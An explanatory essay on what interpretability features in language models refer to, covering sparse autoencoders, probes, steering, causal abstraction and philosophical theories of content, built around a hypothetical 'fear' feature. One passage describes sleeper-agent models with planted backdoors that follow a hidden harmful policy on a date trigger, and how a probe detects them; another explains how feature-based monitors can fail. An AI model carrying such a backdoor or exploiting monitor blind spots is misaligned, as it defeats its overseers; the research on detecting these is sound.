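# What a learned feature in an AI model refers to

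## Features, vehicles and candidate referents

Interpretability research tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, what a trained neural network computes. Much of the current work concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words and fragments of words) and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. Developers choose the training procedure but not the intermediate steps the network learns, so researchers have to look for those steps after training. They usually describe what they find as features, which are patterns of internal activity that they name after something in the world, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or fear.

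A feature's label can be wrong in a way that is hard to notice. Suppose a feature is active in nearly every passage about a frightened person. It may represent the person's fear, or just as well the vocabulary that writers use for fear, and the label "fear" would look right in both cases. Asking what the feature refers to means asking which reading is true and what would make it true.

### Activations, directions and labels

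A language model processes text in layers. At each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, and a neuron is one position in that list. The list also marks a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A direction in that space is a fixed set of weights, one for each neuron. To find how far the activations lie along a direction, one multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results. In a layer with only two neurons, for example, the activations (3, 4) score 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 along the direction (0.6, 0.8), while the activations (4, −3) score 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0. The first neuron is more active in the second case even though the pattern that the direction measures is absent, so a researcher who watched only that neuron would be misled.

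Researchers turned to directions because single neurons were hard to label. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes neurons that respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more things than it has neurons by giving each its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others. On this view, an activation h is roughly a weighted sum of directions, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where the weight αᵢ measures how strongly the feature with direction φᵢ is present. The view has good support for some concepts, but there are known exceptions, including concepts that seem to lie on curved surfaces in activation space rather than along straight lines.

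The sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds such directions without being told in advance what to look for. It is a second network that converts an activation h into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. In the standard version, training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where ĥ is the rebuilt activation. The first term penalises reconstruction errors, the second penalises using many entries at once, and the constant λ sets the balance between them. Each entry of z corresponds to one direction, and the set of directions is called a dictionary. Anthropic trained an SAE with about 34 million entries on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) reports that the company believed even this dictionary was orders of magnitude short of a complete set.

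An SAE produces unnamed directions, and no team can read through millions of them, so a language model usually writes the labels. A program collects passages on which the feature is active, and a language model proposes a description, then uses it to predict the feature's activity on further passages. The correlation between predicted and actual activity is the label's score. Ronge and colleagues stress that such a label is based only on the activating text, so labels for two conditions that always occur in the same passages will get the same score. The feature in their title is labeled "coffee" but activates on "coffins", an unrelated word that shares four letters with it. Researchers at Anthropic have suggested treating automatic labels as hypotheses.

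With a probe, the researcher works in the reverse order, first naming a property, then gathering texts that have it and texts that lack it, and training a simple classifier to tell them apart using the network's activations. A linear probe computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the vector of activations, W holds the weights, b is a constant and g turns the score into a prediction. High accuracy shows that the property can be predicted from the activations, but not that the network uses it. The probe may also have learned to detect something that only correlates with the property. Barez and colleagues give the example of parts of speech, which correlate with word frequency.

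SAEs and probes only read activations, whereas an intervention changes them while the network runs. Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to an activation h, giving h + αv. Patching replaces an activation, or its component along some direction, with the value recorded on a different input. In either case, the researcher compares the output with the output without the intervention. When Anthropic's team held a "transit infrastructure" feature at five times its maximum activation, Claude 3 Sonnet's advice on getting to the grocery store changed from walking to walking across the bridge. Results like this are much stronger evidence than a label that a feature affects the output, though Barez and colleagues caution that one intervention can disturb several features at once. Such results also don't settle what a feature refers to, since steering along a "fear" direction would make the text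 sound frightened whether the direction stood for fear or for the vocabulary of fear.

### One word for two things

Part of the confusion about what features are "of" comes from the word "feature", which researchers use for things both inside and outside a network. Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collected examples from two founding papers of the field. In a 2020 paper on image classifiers by Olah and colleagues, features are mostly inside the network and are "connected by weights". In a 2022 paper on superposition by Elhage and colleagues, they are mostly outside it, such as "the color red, a left-facing curve, or a dog snout". Both papers sometimes use the word in the other sense.

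Papers still differ on whether a feature is part of the input or something inside the network. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activity predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) defines it as a property of the input that the activations encode. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses "feature" for the pattern in the input and "feature vector" for the direction inside the network. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go furthest towards the internal sense. They count any subspace of the representation space as a feature, and require separate evidence to show that it means anything.

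Philosophers of mind standardly distinguish between a representation's vehicle and its content. The vehicle is the internal thing that does the representing, such as a neuron's activity or a direction, and the content is what it represents. The clearest usage keeps "feature" for the vehicle, meaning the pattern that researchers treat as one unit, and "referent" for the object, property or condition that the content picks out. A label is a guess at the content, though not every internal pattern has content. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, reserves the word "representation" for internal entities that stand for something else, while AI researchers commonly apply it to any pattern of activity.

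Distinguishing vehicle from content separates two research questions. The first is where and in what form an image classifier encodes dogs, for example in which layer and whether in one neuron or across many. The second is whether it represents dogs at all, and not just, in Williams's example, "fluffy looking things". Research can answer the first question completely and precisely without answering the second. Most of the tools described above are better at locating vehicles than at determining what they represent.

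### Proximal conditions and distal properties

A feature's rival contents often lie along a chain from the world to the network. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from neuroscience. Certain cells in the visual cortex respond to a brighter patch next to a darker one, and such a cell might represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, or a small element of a visual texture. The edge is a proximal condition, which means it holds in the system's own input. The boundary is a distal property, which means it belongs to the world beyond the input and the input only indicates it. The two usually coincide, but a shadow across a floor produces an edge where there is no boundary, and the boundary of a white cup against a white wall can produce hardly any edge.

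For a language model, the proximal conditions are features of text such as words, punctuation and layout. They are less directly connected to the world than the proximal conditions in vision, because a person produces the text and may be talking about anything. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, considers the suggestion that an internal state might correlate with the word "coconut", which in turn correlates with coconuts near the speaker. But people constantly mention things that are not there, as when they talk about the past, the future, possibilities or fiction. A shadow on the floor is an occasional exception in vision, whereas in text it is normal for the thing mentioned to be absent.

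### A feature labelled "fear"

Suppose an SAE trained on a chatbot yields a direction that is strongly active on ghost stories, messages from people waiting for medical results, and some of the AI assistant's replies. The labelling program names it "fear". At least five candidate referents fit this evidence, and for each there are texts that would help distinguish it from the others.

| Candidate referent | Where it lies | A text that helps to separate it |
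|---|---|---|
| The word "afraid" and its relatives | In the input | "I'm afraid the restaurant is fully booked" |
| A passage whose next words will express fear | In the text that is still to come | A phrasebook page with the heading "Useful sentences in an emergency" |
| A character's fear | In the story | A soldier in a novel jokes with his friends before an attack he does not expect to survive |
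| The real writer's fear | In the world | A brief, businesslike email asking a landlord to change the locks today |
| A state of the AI assistant | In the AI system | A cheerful user mentions that the company will delete the assistant tonight |

The word "afraid" is clearly a proximal condition, and the writer's fear is clearly a distal property. The other three candidates are harder to classify. An upcoming expression of fear is part of the text, but the network has not yet received that part. A character's fear exists only in the story, so there is no frightened person for the feature to correlate with. The assistant's fear is the hardest to classify, because it is unclear whether it would belong to the network or to the character whose lines the network writes, and whether it exists at all.

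These conditions mostly occur together in ordinary text. Joshi and colleagues explain that if sentiment and topic, for example, always change together in the data, a method that learns from those data cannot recover either one separately. The evidence then narrows the possibilities only to an equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that no available observation can distinguish. The five readings of "fear" form such a set until someone collects texts like those in the right-hand column.

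Even those texts may not settle what the feature refers to. If it is active on the sentence about the restaurant, one researcher can conclude that it refers to the word "afraid". Another can reply that it refers to fear and that this activation is a mistake, as when a person takes a coat on a door for an intruder. They accept the same measurement but disagree about what fixes content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) lists the main possibilities: a vehicle's relation to the inputs, to the system's behaviour, to the training examples, or to other vehicles. Experiments can address some of this disagreement, and Harding (2023) has turned philosophical criteria for content into tests for probes and interventions.

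Knowing what a feature refers to would also leave open what the network represents about it. Chalmers points out that the concepts *kill* and *humans* can both be active in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans". Researchers could likewise be certain of the "fear" feature's content without knowing whether the network represented the fear as present, denied or merely supposed.

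Calling such a feature "local" can mean two things. Its referent may be local in place, because it lies in the input and not in the world, as the word "afraid" does, or local in time, because it holds at only one point in the text. Neither implies the other. A document's being a horror story is a fact about the input that holds from the first page to the last, while a real writer's moment of panic belongs to the world and may cover a single sentence. Activity that rises and falls from token to token is therefore evidence that the feature does not refer to a lasting state, but not evidence that it refers only to words. This distinction applies to the emotion vectors measured in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which follow the emotion operative at a given token (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*).

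### What turns on the answer

What a feature refers to matters in practice as soon as someone builds a monitor on it. Suppose a company uses a "fear" feature to alert staff when a user is in danger. If the feature stands for the vocabulary of fear, the alarm will go off for a teenager's horror story but not for a tenant in danger who calmly asks to have the locks changed. Such a monitor fails whenever the proximal condition (here, fearful words) occurs without the distal property (here, danger), or the reverse. Tests on ordinary text will not reveal this weakness, because there the two occur together. Barez and colleagues add that no error appears when a feature stops tracking its concept.

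A detector can work, however, even when it is unclear what its feature refers to. The same survey describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents", which are models with a planted backdoor. Such a model might behave normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but follow a hidden harmful policy when it gives 2024. The researchers asked a question such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, and took the difference between the activations for the answers "yes" and "no". Scores along that direction separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%, which means that a random triggered input outscored a random untriggered one more than 99 times in 100. The researchers attribute this to the two groups of activations lying so far apart that many directions would separate them. The detector is therefore useful for these models, but its success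 is weak evidence that the direction refers to danger and gives little guidance on which changes to the model or input would stop it from working.

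## Carrying information

A natural first answer is that a feature refers to whatever its activity indicates. Tree rings indicate a tree's age because they depend on it, and smoke indicates fire for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the modern form of this idea to a 1977 paper by Dennis Stampe, who considered a photograph of one of two identical twins. The photograph resembles Judy and her sister Trudy equally, so resemblance cannot be what makes it a picture of Judy. It is a picture of Judy because she played the right part in producing it. According to causal theories, a brain state is likewise about dogs because dogs cause it. Interpretability researchers rely on a similar idea when they name a feature after what the passages that activate it have in common.

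### From certainty to bits

Fred Dretske gave the idea an influential form in 1981 by borrowing the concept of information from communication theory. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, write that on his definition a state R carries information about S if, under certain background conditions, P(S | R) = 1 but P(S) is below 1. A fuel gauge meets this definition if, when the wiring is sound, the needle points to "empty" only when the tank is empty.

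A representation that satisfied the definition could never be wrong, because R would never occur without S. Dretske's remedy was to require certainty only during a learning period, after which the state would keep its content and could be wrong. Jerry Fodor objected that nothing marks the end of learning. That is less of a problem for a language model, since its developers stop changing the weights at a definite point. Another of Fodor's objections does apply to language models. Suppose a pupil has learned to apply a mental symbol to dogs and, just after the last lesson, applies it to a fox. A fox in the last lesson would have triggered the symbol too, so the pupil may just as well have learned "dog or fox". The problem is worse for the "fear" feature, whose activity never made fear certain even during training, because the training text would already have included sentences like "I'm afraid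 the restaurant is fully booked".

Most later theories let information come in degrees. The usual measure is mutual information, which comes from Claude Shannon's work of 1948. For a feature's activity V and a property D it is

I(V;D) = Σ p(v,d) log₂ [ p(v,d) / (p(v) p(d)) ],

where the sum runs over every combination of values. Each term compares how often a combination occurs with how often it would occur if V and D were independent, and the total is zero if they are. The same quantity equals H(V) − H(V|D), where H(V) is the uncertainty about V and H(V|D) is the uncertainty that remains once D is known. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

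### Cows on dark nights

Suppose horses trigger a brain state, and cows on dark nights trigger it too. If the state's content is whatever causes it, the content seems to be "horse or cow on a dark night", so the state is correct when such a cow triggers it. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. The distality problem concerns the causal chain between the horse and the state. The horse reflects light, the light forms an image on the retina, and the image excites the optic nerve. The brain state covaries with each of these links, so a theory has to explain why the state is about the horse and not the retinal image.

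Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, asked whether any rule that uses only causes and probabilities can solve both the disjunction problem and the distality problem. They counted a rule as passing if it delivered the ordinary content under even one possible assignment of probabilities. They tried eight basic rules and 240 combinations of them. Some passed on disjunction and some on distality, but none on both.

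Two of the basic rules show why this is hard. Under the first, the content is the condition that is most probable given the state. This rule can never favour "horse" over "horse or cow", because "horse or cow" is always at least as probable. Under the second, the content is the condition under which the state is most probable. This rule can favour "horse", because the probability of the state given "horse or cow" is a weighted average of its probabilities given each animal and cannot exceed the higher one. But it cannot favour the horse over the retinal image, because the horse triggers the state only through the image and does not always produce one.

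Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply these problems to machine learning, arguing that covariance between activations and the world cannot by itself establish what a model represents. They also cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues that larger models have more accidental correlations between activations and target properties. In a large enough network, a researcher who looks for a correlate of fear is likely to find one, whether or not the network uses it.

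### Why the input wins

A theorem of information theory makes the distality problem especially hard to solve. Let D be a distal property, such as a tenant's fear, X the whole input text and V the activity of a feature. While the model runs, its weights are fixed and it receives only text, so D can affect V only through X. Once X is known, D therefore gives no further information about V: I(V;D|X) = 0. Roche and Sober include the same condition, which they call "screening off", in their statement of the distality problem.

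The information that X and D together carry about V splits up in two ways:

I(V;X,D) = I(V;X) + I(V;D|X) = I(V;D) + I(V;X|D).

Since I(V;D|X) is zero, it follows that I(V;X) = I(V;D) + I(V;X|D). Mutual information is never negative, so

I(V;D) ≤ I(V;X).

By the data-processing inequality, a feature depends on a distal property D at most as strongly as it depends on the input. The two dependences are equal only if the input makes no difference to the feature beyond what D already determines. So if a feature's content is whatever it depends on most strongly, a distal property can never be selected over the input. Training doesn't change this result. It may well store facts about the world in the weights, but the weights are the same for every passage, so they cannot explain why the feature is active on one passage and not on another.

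The condition "text of the kind that activates this feature" always carries all the information there is about V, since a feature's activity is a function of the input. But it fails as a candidate for content, because the feature could never be wrong about it.

The gap can be large. Suppose half of all passages show a frightened character, and fear words such as "afraid" occur in 90% of those passages and 10% of the others. Suppose also that the "fear" feature is active exactly when those words occur.

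| | Fear words, feature active | No fear words, feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Frightened character | 45% of passages | 5% |
| No frightened character | 5% | 45% |

The feature is active on half the passages, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. The words fully determine whether it is active, so it carries 1 bit of information about them. It carries 0.9 × log₂(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.05/0.25), or about 0.53 bits, about whether the character is frightened. The remaining 0.47 bits are I(V;X|D), which measures how much the feature still depends on the wording once we know whether the character is frightened.

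Half a bit of information about the character's fear is enough to make "fear" look like a good label. Predicting the feature's activity from the character's fear would be right nine times in ten, and the correlation would be 0.8. But suppose words and fear vary independently, with fear words in half of the frightened passages and half of the calm ones. The feature then still carries 1 bit about the words but 0 bits about the fear, so the label predicts the feature's activity no better than chance.

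Ordinary text can also reveal the difference if it contains some exceptions. Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, describes how neuroscientists use encoding models, which predict neural activity from several candidate properties at once and estimate what each contributes on its own. The fusiform face area, a brain region that responds strongly to faces, also responds to birds in bird-watchers and to cars in car experts, so it might respond to any object the viewer is expert at telling apart. Because people are experts on faces, the two explanations are hard to separate without such cases. In the example above, an encoding model would find that fear contributes nothing once the words are included. Poldrack adds that the method tests only the properties researchers include, and the true one may be a correlate that nobody thought of.

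### Many routes to one property

Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* describes Dretske's later answer (1986) to the distality problem. The answer concerns organisms that can detect the same thing in more than one way. A bacterium that finds north with a single inner magnet has only one route from the world to its inner state, and Dretske conceded that there is no principled way to give such a state a distal content. But if an animal detects snakes by both sight and sound, its inner state is about the snake, which is common to both routes, and not about the look or the sound, because either can trigger the state.

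Mutual information supports part of this argument. Suppose the "fear" feature responds to three cues, which are fear words, trembling hands and short, broken sentences. Each occurs in 90% of frightened passages and 10% of the others, independently of the other two within each group, and the feature is active when at least two are present. It then carries about 0.56 bits about any single cue but about 0.82 bits about fear. A feature can therefore carry more information about a distal property than about any single cue, but not more than about the cues combined, since this feature carries the full 1 bit about whether at least two of the three are present.

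The argument therefore needs a reason to exclude combinations of cues. Dretske's reason is that some animals learn new cues. A kangaroo rat that recognises rattlesnakes by sight and sound may learn to recognise their smell too, so no finite list of cues gives the state a content that stays the same over time. "Snake" does. Garson prefers to put the point in terms of functions, and says the rat's detection system has the function of responding to whatever cues learning supplies, rather than to a particular list. *Perceiving the World Outside* (Schulte 2018) relies instead on mechanisms of perceptual constancy, such as the one that keeps a tennis ball's apparent size steady while its image on the retina grows and shrinks. It excludes combinations by adding the condition that a state's content must be the least disjunctive of its normal causes. Garson accepts the result but calls the condition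 ad hoc.

On Dretske's view, a "fear" feature that responded only to fear words would not represent fear. The case that it did would be much stronger if it also responded to trembling hands, to a locked door in a ghost story and to the same scenes in other languages. This prediction is useful, but it leaves two difficulties. First, a deployed model has stopped training, so the set of cues its feature responds to may be fixed. The model might still pick up new cues within a single text. If a novel mentions early on that Marta hums when she is frightened, a researcher could check whether the feature becomes active when she hums two chapters later. Second, the same cues indicate more than one distal property. Trembling hands and locked doors are signs of danger as well as fear, and the argument gives no reason to choose between them.

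### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution asks which causal links would survive the loss of which others. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, a symbol means X if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that Xs cause the symbol.
2. Anything else that causes the symbol does so only because Xs do, and not the other way round.
3. This dependence holds at a given time and is not merely a matter of how the links arose.

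Cows on dark nights trigger the symbol "horse" only because horses do. If horses stopped triggering it, so would the cows that look like horses in the dark. Better lighting would stop the cows from triggering it, but horses still would. The symbol therefore means "horse", and the cows trigger it in error.

Under Fodor's theory, a "fear" feature that responds only to words has the content "fear words". If writers replaced "afraid" and its relatives with newly invented words, frightened characters would no longer activate the feature, but the old words still would. If an engineer instead edited the network so that the old words no longer activated the feature, frightened characters would no longer activate it either. The feature's link to fear therefore depends on its link to the words, and not the reverse. Fodor discussed the same difficulty for sensory images and gave two reasons for thinking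 that his theory escapes it. Adams and Aizawa (1997) dispute both in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*.

Extra routes helped Dretske's theory, but they leave Fodor's unable to assign any content, because it needs one link to be fundamental. If the feature responds to words, trembling hands and broken sentences, cutting any one of these links leaves the others working, so none of them is fundamental. The link from fear isn't fundamental either, since each cue would still activate the feature even if it no longer had any connection with fear.

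Fear might be a better candidate for what the feature refers to if the history of how the feature was learned counted. The network may have learned to respond to these words partly because frightened characters behave in ways that help to predict the text. But Fodor's third condition excludes history, and he needs that condition to deal with cases like Pavlov's dogs. The bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so first, yet salivation does not mean "food".

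Steering creates a further problem for the second condition. According to the encyclopedia, Adams and Aizawa objected in 1994 that a drug or an electrode can produce almost any brain state, whatever that state's connection to the outside world. Steering can likewise activate a feature, whether or not frightened characters also activate it. Taken literally, the condition then fails for every feature that anyone can steer. A defender of the theory could exclude such interventions, but would need a reason that does not already assume what the feature is about.

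### The strongest dependence

Other theorists accept that information comes in degrees and assign content to whatever depends most closely on the state. Chris Eliasmith's version covers all causally related events and measures the dependence "under all stimulus conditions". Usher's *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001) sets two conditions for a state Rᵢ to represent Sᵢ:

- P(Rᵢ | Sᵢ) > P(Rᵢ | Sⱼ) for every other candidate Sⱼ;
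- P(Sᵢ | Rᵢ) > P(Sᵢ | Rⱼ) for every other state Rⱼ.

Dogs must activate a DOG state more reliably than wolves or fat cats do, and a dog must be more likely to be present when the DOG state is active than when a broader MAMMAL state is active. Neither condition requires certainty, so the DOG state can sometimes be wrong.

Both theories give "fear words" as the content in the numerical example. The feature is active on every passage with fear words but on only 90% of those with a frightened character, and it carries 1 bit of information about the words but only 0.53 bits about the fear. Eliasmith's "all stimulus conditions" further weakens the case for fear as the content, since these conditions would include passages that have fear words without a frightened character, or the reverse. Artiga and Sebastián argue that such theories will generally move the content closer to the state in the causal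 chain, from faces to things that look like faces and then to whatever last triggers the state.

Eliasmith tries to prevent this by excluding any candidate that the system's own computations connect with the state. For a language model, that would rule out activity in earlier layers, but arguably not the words on the page, which lie outside the network. Artiga and Sebastián add that this rule excludes too much, because some brain states represent other states of the brain or body. If a "fear" feature stood for a condition of the AI system itself, the rule could exclude that condition too.

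Their other main objection concerns how common things are. The drone-fly is harmless but looks like a honeybee, and predators avoid both. Suppose a predator's brain state activates after 60% of its encounters with each insect, and 60% of the insects the predator meets are drone-flies. Most activations then come from drone-flies, and Usher's first condition gives neither insect as the content. Yet the predator's refusal to eat makes sense only if the state stands for a bee or something dangerous. *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience* (Baker, Lansdell and Kording, 2021) makes a similar point about animals that flee from a dark, growing shape. The neural activity may closely match the pattern of light, but fleeing is worthwhile because of danger, and the light is not dangerous.

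Artiga and Sebastián object that, on such theories, killing some bees could change what a predator's state represents. What a language model's feature represents would be just as easy to change. If the model switches from reading novels to reading customer-service email, where "I'm afraid" usually introduces a refusal, its "fear" feature carries less information about fear, although nothing in the network has changed. Anyone who defines content by mutual information has to say which body of text supplies the probabilities, and why.

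In *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, Heemskerk (2024) defends a more guarded version called maxMI and argues that parts of neuroscience already rely on it. On this view, a state's content is the item in a restricted set of candidates that shares the most mutual information with the state. The candidates must vary in ways that the senses can discriminate, and later parts of the system must be able to use the state's own values. The set also depends on the state's function, meaning what it contributes to some capacity of the whole system, regardless of how it came to do so. For a neuron that helps to recognise faces, the candidates might be the distance between the eyes, the distance between the ears and the width of the mouth. If several candidates tie, Heemskerk accepts that the content is indeterminate between them.

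What the "fear" feature refers to depends on how the candidates are chosen. If the feature's function is to help the model follow characters' emotions, the candidates may be fear, anger and grief, and fear could easily rank first. If its function is to help predict the next word, the candidates include fear words, which rank above fear in the numerical example because they have 1 bit of mutual information with the feature, compared with 0.53 for fear. Heemskerk would not necessarily regard the second result as a mistake, because maxMI is meant for explanations of how a system does something, and the model may well use the words to do it. The result would still disappoint a company that wanted to know whether its alarm responds to frightened people. Mutual information ranks the candidates in either case, but fear can rank first only if the feature's function excludes the words as candidates.

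## Use and misrepresentation

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses a map of Toronto to show that carrying information about something is not enough to represent it. The map carries information about the city's streets, but also about the ink its printer had in stock. It represents the streets rather than the ink because drivers use what it shows about the streets to choose a route. The "fear" feature likewise carries information about words, characters and dangers at once. Perhaps it refers to whichever of these the rest of the network uses it to track.

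### Three criteria and their tests

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

1. Information: the pattern of activations bears information about the property.
2. Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation: the activations on a particular input could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

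Harding offers these as building blocks that rival theories of content can share, not as a complete theory. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) has since adopted them for the branch of interpretability that looks for causal explanations of what networks do.

To test whether activations carry information about a property, researchers train a probe to predict the property from the activations. The activations pass if the probe's error is low enough on inputs outside its training set, because low error guarantees a minimum amount of mutual information between the activations and the property.

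Harding tests for use with an intervention she calls "ablate". It must make probes for the property less certain while leaving the predictions of probes for every other property roughly unchanged. She calls the second requirement the control condition. If the output then gets worse "in an expected way", the network was using the information. In an example a referee gave her, a model continues the phrase "the man with the children", giving "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. Suppose an intervention removes the information that the subject is singular. A change to 50% each would be evidence that the model had been using that information. A change to 99% "was" and 1% "were" would not be, even if the prediction were worse, because the verb is still singular.

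Probes only stand in for the later layers, because nobody can directly observe how those layers use the activations. Harding therefore requires the result to hold for every plausible probe, which in practice means training several.

The test for misrepresentation uses an intervention called "correct", which changes the activations to move the probes' predictions towards the true answer, again under the control condition. If the output improves in an expected way, the activations misrepresented the property. Suppose the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If the researcher is right, changing the activations until the probes predict "noun" should make BERT more confident that the sentence is grammatical.

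This test applies to the dispute about "I'm afraid the restaurant is fully booked", in which one researcher concluded that the "fear" feature refers to the word "afraid" and the other called its activity a mistake. If the activity is a mistake, lowering the feature on this sentence should help the model predict what comes next, perhaps an offer of another table. If the feature refers to the word, its activity is correct and lowering it should not help. But an improvement would not show that the feature refers to a character's fear. It would equally support the reading that the feature refers to upcoming expressions of fear, because no such expression is about to follow either.

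### Why erasing a property is not enough

To test whether a network uses a property, researchers often erase the property from the activations with iterative null space projection (INLP). They train a linear probe for the property, remove the part of each activation that the probe reads, and repeat with a new probe on what is left until no linear probe can find the property. If the network then does its task worse, it seems to have been using that property.

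Harding objects that nothing makes INLP satisfy the control condition. Erasing one direction also erases part of every direction that is not at right angles to it. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and a probe for fear uses the direction (1, 0) while a probe for fear words uses (0.8, 0.6). The activation (3, 1) scores 3 on both. Erasing the fear direction leaves (0, 1), which lowers the fear score to 0 but also lowers the fear-word score to 0.6. If the output then gets worse, the network may have been using either property. Some overlap is unavoidable when there are more properties than neurons.

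INLP can also miss a property that the network uses, because a non-linear probe can sometimes still find the property after INLP has removed it for every linear probe. Harding nevertheless accepts INLP as coarse evidence and as a way to find the part of activation space where finer interventions are worth trying. She suggests adjusting an activation in small steps that change the probe's prediction for the hypothesised property, with a penalty for changing the prediction for any listed confounder. This protects only against the listed confounders. If two properties are so closely correlated in the training data that no intervention can change one without the other, Harding allows that there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent.

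### Swapping states between inputs

Causal abstraction tests a hypothesis about the whole computation, whereas INLP tests one property at a time. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm, called the high-level model, and matches each of its variables to an internal state of the network. The test is an interchange intervention, a form of patching in which the researcher copies the internal state from a run on one input (the source) into a run on another (the base). The researcher can predict the result by running the algorithm on the base input with the matching variable set to its source value.

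The match is exact if, for every intervention i on the network L,

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)),

where H is the algorithm, τ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. In words, intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. In practice researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which the two outputs agree. A score of 1 for every variable, according to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), indicates that all possible interventions have the same effect in both.

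*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) explains the method with a task that psychologists have given to children and apes. The input is a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. The obvious algorithm records whether the shapes are the same in one variable, B₁, and whether the faces have the same expression in another, B₂, then compares the two.

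| Run | B₁: same shape | B₂: same expression | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: two diamonds, two smiling faces | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Source: a diamond and a square, a smiling and a frowning face | No | No | Yes |
| Base, with B₂ copied from the source | Yes | No | No |

The answer is "yes" for both inputs, but the algorithm predicts "no" after the swap. A state that stored only the final answer would fail this test, because copying it would leave the answer at "yes".

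Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a small network in which two neurons together serve as B₂. With the two faces coded as numbers x₃ and x₄, one neuron computes max(0, x₃ − x₄) and the other computes max(0, x₄ − x₃), so both are zero exactly when the faces match. In trained networks, a variable rarely has its own group of neurons like this. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, trained a network on an abstract version of the task and could not match the two variables to separate groups of neurons with more than 73% accuracy. When they let an optimiser choose directions in activation space instead, accuracy reached 100%. A rival algorithm that stores only the identity of the first object never scored above 55%, where guessing would give about 50%.

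B₂ meets Harding's three criteria. It carries information about whether the expressions match, the final step uses that information, and B₂ would be wrong if someone set it to "no" while both faces were smiling. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that whatever state of a network plays the role of B₂ inherits its content. They assume for simplicity, though, that the inputs and outputs already have content. B₂ represents sameness of expression if the inputs stand for faces, but something like sameness of the line drawn for the mouth if they stand for drawings, and the swaps have the same results in both cases.

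Swapping also assumes that the source run was correct. Harding points out that the copied state is useful as a sample of a property only if the network did not misrepresent that property in the source input, and the input does not guarantee this.

### What use can settle

A perfect score can support the wrong label even when all the candidates concern the input. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also studied a version of BERT that judges whether one sentence makes another true. The two sentences differ by one word, as in "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and "A man is talking to someone in a car". They hypothesized that BERT computes whether the first word entails the second, as "taxi" entails "car". They found a state in the ninth layer that passed the swap test with 100% accuracy.

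They then searched within that state for a smaller one that held the identity of just one of the words, and found it with 97–98% accuracy. The state that seemed to represent entailment actually stored the two words, from which later layers could work out the relation. Copying both words into another run has the same effect on the answer as copying the relation between them, so only the second test, which moved one word without the other, could distinguish the two. In the network that compared pairs of objects, the same search reached only about 50% accuracy, which supports the reading that its state encodes sameness.

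Intervening on a feature provides evidence about what it refers to only when competing hypotheses predict different outputs. For example, a feature might refer to a character's fear or to the vocabulary of fear. These hypotheses predict different outputs for a story about a soldier who jokes before an attack, because his fear may affect what he does next even though no fear words have appeared.

For other candidates, there may be no such case. Suppose a chatbot receives the message "Please change the locks today", once from a tenant in danger and once from a novelist trying out dialogue. The tenant's fear can affect the network only through the text, so if the rest of the conversation is the same, swapping the feature's activation between the two runs changes nothing. Use alone therefore cannot show that a feature refers to a writer's actual fear rather than to the kind of text a frightened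 writer would produce.

How much a score means also depends on how freely the researcher may match variables to states. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a theorem by Sutter and colleagues (2025) showing that, with no limit on the mapping and under fairly weak assumptions about the network, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. These matches require very complicated mappings, so one response is to allow only simple ones, such as rotations of activation space. Another is to test the match on new kinds of input. If a child who has learned the task with shapes and faces also succeeds with pairs of arrows, that is evidence for a general representation of sameness. If the child fails, B₂ at best represents sameness within a narrower domain.

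### What activates a feature and what it does

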